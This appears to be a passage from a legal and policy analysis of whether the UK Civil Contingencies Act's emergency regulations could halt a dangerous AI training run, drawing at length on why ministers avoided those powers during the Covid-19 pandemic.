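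To avoid a gap, ministers would make the second set on 1 September, to take effect at midnight that night. The 30-day limit includes the day the regulations are made, so they would lapse at the end of 30 September and extend the halt by only 29 days. A third set made on 30 September would probably fall during the recess for the party conferences, and Parliament would have to meet by 4 October. Keeping a halt in force for a year would take thirteen sets of regulations and 26 votes.

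Meeting the conditions again would be harder in some ways. After the live attack, ministers could still rely on an emergency that "has occurred", but they would need a reason why its effects still called for new law. In the case of the training run, the danger might be just as great in September, since the company would still have the model and want to finish it. Urgency would be the hardest condition to meet. The need for a rule may be urgent in August because nobody foresaw the problem, but ministers would have had a month to write a Bill by September and four months by December.

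The evidence might also change. If the Institute spends August testing the model and finds that it can disable a hospital network, the second order will be easier to defend than the first. If the tests find nothing, ministers should let the halt end.

### Could renewal sustain a long halt to training?

The argument that a halt could be repeatedly renewed is that the Act sets no limit on renewals and MPs rejected an attempt to add one. Oliver Heald proposed that any series of regulations for the same emergency should end after ninety days, but the committee voted this down by nine to seven. Alexander had argued that any fixed limit would be arbitrary, because an emergency might last a few days longer than the limit, or change so quickly that an Act passed to deal with it would soon be out of date. His argument applies well to AI, since nobody can say in advance how long it will take to make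 a dangerous model safe. Supporters could add that Parliament would vote on the halt every month, and so supervise it far more closely than most permanent laws.

The opposing argument is that a year-long halt is a policy, which Parliament should make by passing an Act. Heald asked Alexander whether he wanted to live in a country where emergency regulations could continue for years with no end in sight. Allan thought ministers would be tempted to renew regulations because it was easier than passing a Bill, and that a government with a majority would always win the vote. Alexander himself said that if an emergency was clearly going to last for a substantial time, the government could replace the regulations with an Act whenever possible. *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, from the Institute for Government, also treats the Civil Contingencies Act as a last resort for when ministers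 cannot pass primary legislation. A company could use all of this in court, where each renewal would be harder to defend than the one before.

The objectors are right about a long halt, but they would have less reason to object to two or three sets of regulations. Stopping a dangerous run for sixty or ninety days while Parliament debates a Bill uses a temporary power for a temporary purpose. Publishing the Bill during the first thirty days would let ministers tell Parliament and the courts when the regulations would no longer be needed. If Parliament rejected the Bill, ministers could hardly keep using emergency regulations to impose what it had refused to enact.

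The Covid-19 Inquiry has suggested a similar role for the Act in pandemics, as an interim framework until Parliament passes something more specific. It also called for a review of the time limits and the triple lock. The UK Government agreed, and its review, which will cover both pandemics and other crises that affect many systems at once, is due before Parliament by March 2027. Longer time limits would make a halt to training easier to sustain, but would weaken the main protection against keeping one in place too long.

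## Why the powers were not used in the pandemic

In March 2020 ministers shut down much of national life without using Part 2, mainly because they already had a public health Act and Parliament could pass another in a week. In an AI emergency they would have no comparable Act, and a fast attack would not leave Parliament a week to pass one. Ministers also said publicly that a danger known about in advance could not be an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act. The Act's text does not support that reading, which would rule out Part 2 for many AI risks because people have discussed them for years.

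In July 2026 the Cabinet Office confirmed that no government had ever used Part 2. Any use since then would almost certainly have been noticed, because emergency regulations need votes in both Houses. Governments responded to swine flu in 2009, the Salisbury nerve agent attack in 2018 and Covid-19 without using Part 2.

### What happened in March 2020

Ministers first used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 against the virus in February 2020, to let officials detain possibly infected people for screening or treatment. Part 2A of the Act, which Parliament added in 2008 after the 2003 SARS outbreak, lets ministers make regulations to protect the public from infectious disease.

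The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March. It became law on 25 March, after seven days in Parliament, and MPs and peers left that day for a four-week recess. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* records that Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, told people on television on 23 March to stay at home, and that the lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March.

Ministers made the lockdown regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the Coronavirus Act, which had become law the day before. The Coronavirus Act ran to more than 340 pages and included a power to ban gatherings, but most of it was about keeping services going. It let retired doctors return to work quickly, extended sick pay and allowed more court hearings by video. By mid-November 2020 ministers had made 294 sets of pandemic regulations, only 17 of them under the Coronavirus Act,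 according to Hansard Society figures cited in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021). Moosavian, Blick and Clive Walker, a law professor who co-wrote a book on the Civil Contingencies Act, are the main critics of the decision not to use Part 2.

There is little public record of how ministers made that decision. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) says the government "carefully considered" the powers during the pandemic and did not need them, but gives no details. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one director general in the health department was responsible for both the Coronavirus Act and many of the regulations under the 1984 Act. The Cabinet Office was responsible for Part 2. Health officials knew the 1984 Act and had already used it against this virus, and Moosavian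 and colleagues accept that this familiarity was probably part of the explanation.

### Can a known danger be an emergency?

Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, gave the best-known reason on 19 March. He told MPs that the government had known about the problem too early for it to "qualify as an emergency" under the Act. He said that, according to legal experts, ministers who have time to introduce emergency legislation must have known about the danger long enough for the Act not to apply.

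This misreads the Act. Neither section 19 nor section 21 mentions when anyone first knew of the danger. As Moosavian and colleagues point out, Part 1 requires local bodies to spend time and money planning for emergencies, which would be strange if planning for an event stopped it from counting as an emergency. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the government's own National Risk Register.

Daniel Greenberg, the Speaker's Counsel (a senior legal adviser to the Commons), apparently disagreed with Rees-Mogg too. The Conservative MP David Davis told the Commons on 23 March that Greenberg had confirmed "unequivocally" that the powers were appropriate for the situation.

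Rees-Mogg also made a better argument, that ministers should pass a Bill if they have time. Ministers had told Parliament much the same in 2004, although section 21 does not require it. The policy is sensible and explains the Coronavirus Act fairly well, but it does not explain the lockdown, because ministers did not put the stay-at-home rule in the Coronavirus Bill.

### Did the 1984 Act rule out Part 2?

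Johnson gave a different reason on 2 November 2020. He said that under the triple lock there "must not be existing powers elsewhere", and that the 1984 Act offered clear powers to impose restrictions.

He overstated the test, since doubt about another law's scope or effectiveness can be enough to meet it. Several senior lawyers questioned whether the 1984 Act allowed ministers to confine healthy people to their homes, and the Court of Appeal did not settle the point in the government's favour until December 2020. Ministers could have relied on that doubt to use Part 2 in March 2020.

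The Act does not oblige ministers to use Part 2 when they are confident that they have another power, and the courts eventually agreed that they had the one they used. Johnson's choice was therefore lawful, even though he described the test badly.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee took a view closer to Johnson's, calling section 21(5), on existing legislation, a "significant barrier" to using Part 2. Moosavian and colleagues reply that no minister has claimed that this subsection stopped the government, which is hard to reconcile with the statement by Johnson that they quote a few pages later. Their better reply is that the section lets the government judge how well existing legislation would work.

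### Whether Part 2 would have meant more scrutiny

The government gave its third reason in a reply to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. It described Part 2 as a last resort for when Parliament cannot pass even a fast-tracked Bill, because a Bill lets Parliament examine measures before they become law.

That is a fair defence of the Coronavirus Act, although Parliament had only a week to examine more than 340 pages. It does not apply to the lockdown regulations, which ministers made under an urgent procedure in the 1984 Act, with no vote beforehand. MPs and peers therefore had less control over those regulations than they would have had under Part 2.

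| | Part 2 | 1984 Act, urgent procedure | Coronavirus Act 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | Within seven days of laying | Within 28 days, not counting long recesses | Before the Act took effect |
| Could Parliament amend it? | Yes | No | Yes, while it was a Bill |
| Expiry | Thirty days at most | Six months, for the first lockdown regulations | Two years, which ministers could extend by six months at a time |

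If ministers had made the lockdown regulations under Part 2 on the evening of 23 March, the instruction to stay at home would have had legal force at once, instead of three days later. Both Houses were sitting and could have voted before the recess. The regulations would have lapsed at the end of 21 April, the day the Commons returned, and ministers would have needed a second set and two more votes to continue the lockdown. MPs did not vote on the actual lockdown regulations until 4 May, 39 days after ministers made them.

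Scrutiny did not improve much afterwards. Moosavian and colleagues report that 41 of the 294 sets of regulations took effect before ministers had laid them before Parliament. In September 2020 the Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, complained that ministers often published important regulations only hours before they took effect. Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, promised advance votes on significant national measures "wherever possible". The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee called ministers' inability to answer basic questions "lamentable and unacceptable", but it was criticising their accountability, not their choice of Act.

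Walker and his co-authors suspect that ministers wanted to avoid closer oversight, and point to the 2019 Conservative manifesto, which was unenthusiastic about the Human Rights Act and judicial review. The human rights part of this theory is weak, because courts can quash regulations made under either the 1984 Act or Part 2 for breaching Convention rights. Avoiding Parliament is a more plausible motive, since the parliamentary deadlines in the 1984 Act are much looser. But the critics infer that motive from the choice of the 1984 Act, and the Act's familiarity also explains that choice.

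The critics are right that Part 2 was available and that Parliament would have had more control. Their suggestion that it could have been the main law for the whole pandemic is less convincing. Penny Mordaunt, speaking for the government on 23 March 2020, dismissed the thirty-day limit on emergency regulations as too short. The critics answer that the limit is short on purpose, so that ministers have to keep explaining themselves. But England did not lift most of its restrictions until 19 July 2021. Keeping them in force under Part 2 would have taken about seventeen sets of regulations and 34 votes, not counting any changes to the rules. Part 2 also could not have authorised the new video hearings in criminal cases, because emergency regulations cannot alter criminal procedure.

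More votes would not necessarily have meant better scrutiny, since the critics themselves describe attendance in Parliament during those months as abysmal. Part 2 would have been most useful in the first month, when temporary regulations could have kept people at home while Parliament took longer over the Coronavirus Bill.

### What the reviews have concluded

In its 2022 review, the Cabinet Office recommended almost no change to the emergency powers. It found them fit for purpose as a last resort, and concluded that the triple lock should stay as it was and that ministers should keep relying on sector-specific laws wherever possible. Of those who answered a consultation question on the triple lock, 77 per cent opposed changing it. This is modest evidence, because only 214 people and organisations responded on the Act, and none had seen Part 2 in use.

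The only change it proposed to Part 2 was to abolish the Regional Nominated Coordinators. The role belonged to a network of regional government offices that closed in 2010, and 74 per cent of respondents wanted the role abolished. Until Parliament changes the Act, an AI order would have to include a post that the government thinks is obsolete.

The Covid-19 Inquiry was more open to change. Besides suggesting Part 2 as a stopgap, it asked for clear guidance on when ministers could use the Act. It also wanted Parliament to approve sweeping public health regulations in draft, with exceptions allowed only under clear criteria. Regulations made without that approval would normally expire within two months.

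On 25 March 2026, the UK Government agreed to look again at its guidance on Part 2, but would not commit to draft approval (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 25th March 2026*, 2026). It said that the government of the day would decide the right procedure. A future government could therefore choose again not to use Part 2.

The Bingham Centre's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) proposes amending the 1984 Act rather than giving Part 2 a larger role in pandemics. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), apparently from the same commission, rejects the idea that the Civil Contingencies Act would generally suit public health emergencies. It favours a framework that Parliament designs in advance, with further Acts to deal with surprises. This is a good argument against Walker and his co-authors on pandemics, because Parliament can improve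 the existing 1984 Act. It would not help with AI until Parliament had created a comparable framework.

The Cabinet Office asked three questions about Part 2 in its 2026 call for views:

1. Are the conditions in the triple lock still appropriate, and if not, how could the government improve them?
2. How appropriate are the rules on using emergency powers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland?
3. Is there anything else to say about Part 2, in no more than 250 words?

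The first question reopens an issue the government had treated as settled in 2022. None of the three questions mentions AI, but respondents could have used them to ask for clearer rules on preventing a disaster or on dangers that develop slowly. The call closed on 4 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office promised to respond within twelve weeks, that is, by 27 December.

Elsewhere in the paper, the Cabinet Office asked whether the Act should cover more operators of critical national infrastructure. This question may matter more for data centres, which the government has classed as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. If their operators became Category 2 responders under Part 1, with a duty to share information, officials might learn in advance which hospitals depended on which data centre.

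### How far the comparison with AI holds

A company ordered to stop a training run could make almost the same argument as Rees-Mogg, saying that dangerous AI is a known problem and not an emergency because researchers and developers have warned about it for years. A court would probably give his remark little weight, because he was speaking more than fifteen years after Parliament passed the Act, and the Act has no rule that a known problem cannot be an emergency. People can also know that some AI model may become dangerous without knowing which one or when, just as officials had expected a pandemic for years without being able to say when it would come.

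The argument that there is time to pass a Bill is harder to answer. If testers expect a model to become dangerous in four months, the company can point out that Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in seven days. But officials had been working on a draft pandemic flu Bill since an exercise in 2016. A Bill to halt AI training would need similar preparation to pass as quickly.

Johnson's reason, the main legal one for avoiding Part 2 in 2020, would not apply to the training run. Parliament had given ministers a broad power to make rules about infectious disease twelve years before they needed it for Covid-19, but no existing law lets them make comparable rules about which models a company may train or run.

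In the live attack, though, the pandemic may be a good guide to how ministers would behave. They would probably start with the most familiar power and stretch it if necessary. In 2020, they first used the 1984 Act to detain people who might be infected, and within about six weeks they were using it to confine nearly everyone. With AI, they might stretch section 132 of the Communications Act to cover a data centre. The courts upheld the lockdown regulations, but they might not accept such a broad use of a law that Parliament wrote for telephone companies.

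The scrutiny argument for Part 2 also changes when the aim is to halt a training run. In 2020, Part 2 would have given Parliament more say than the alternative, which was a law with weaker controls. To stop a training run, ministers could instead introduce a Bill, which would give Parliament more say than Part 2, or press the company in private to stop, which might work but would give Parliament no say.

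A lockdown needed tens of millions of people to change their behaviour for months, so a thirty-day law was a poor fit. Switching off machines in one building would need perhaps a few dozen people to co-operate for a few days. By 23 March 2020, however, people in Britain were already dying of the virus, and ministers had seen in Italy's hospitals what might come next. Ministers facing a training run would have test results and a forecast, and would be asking Parliament to act on a kind of disaster that nobody had yet seen.

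The Cabinet Office also warns planners at every level not to assume that emergency powers will be available. Pandemic planners can easily follow this advice because they can rely on the 1984 Act, but planners who need to stop a dangerous AI training run have no such fallback.
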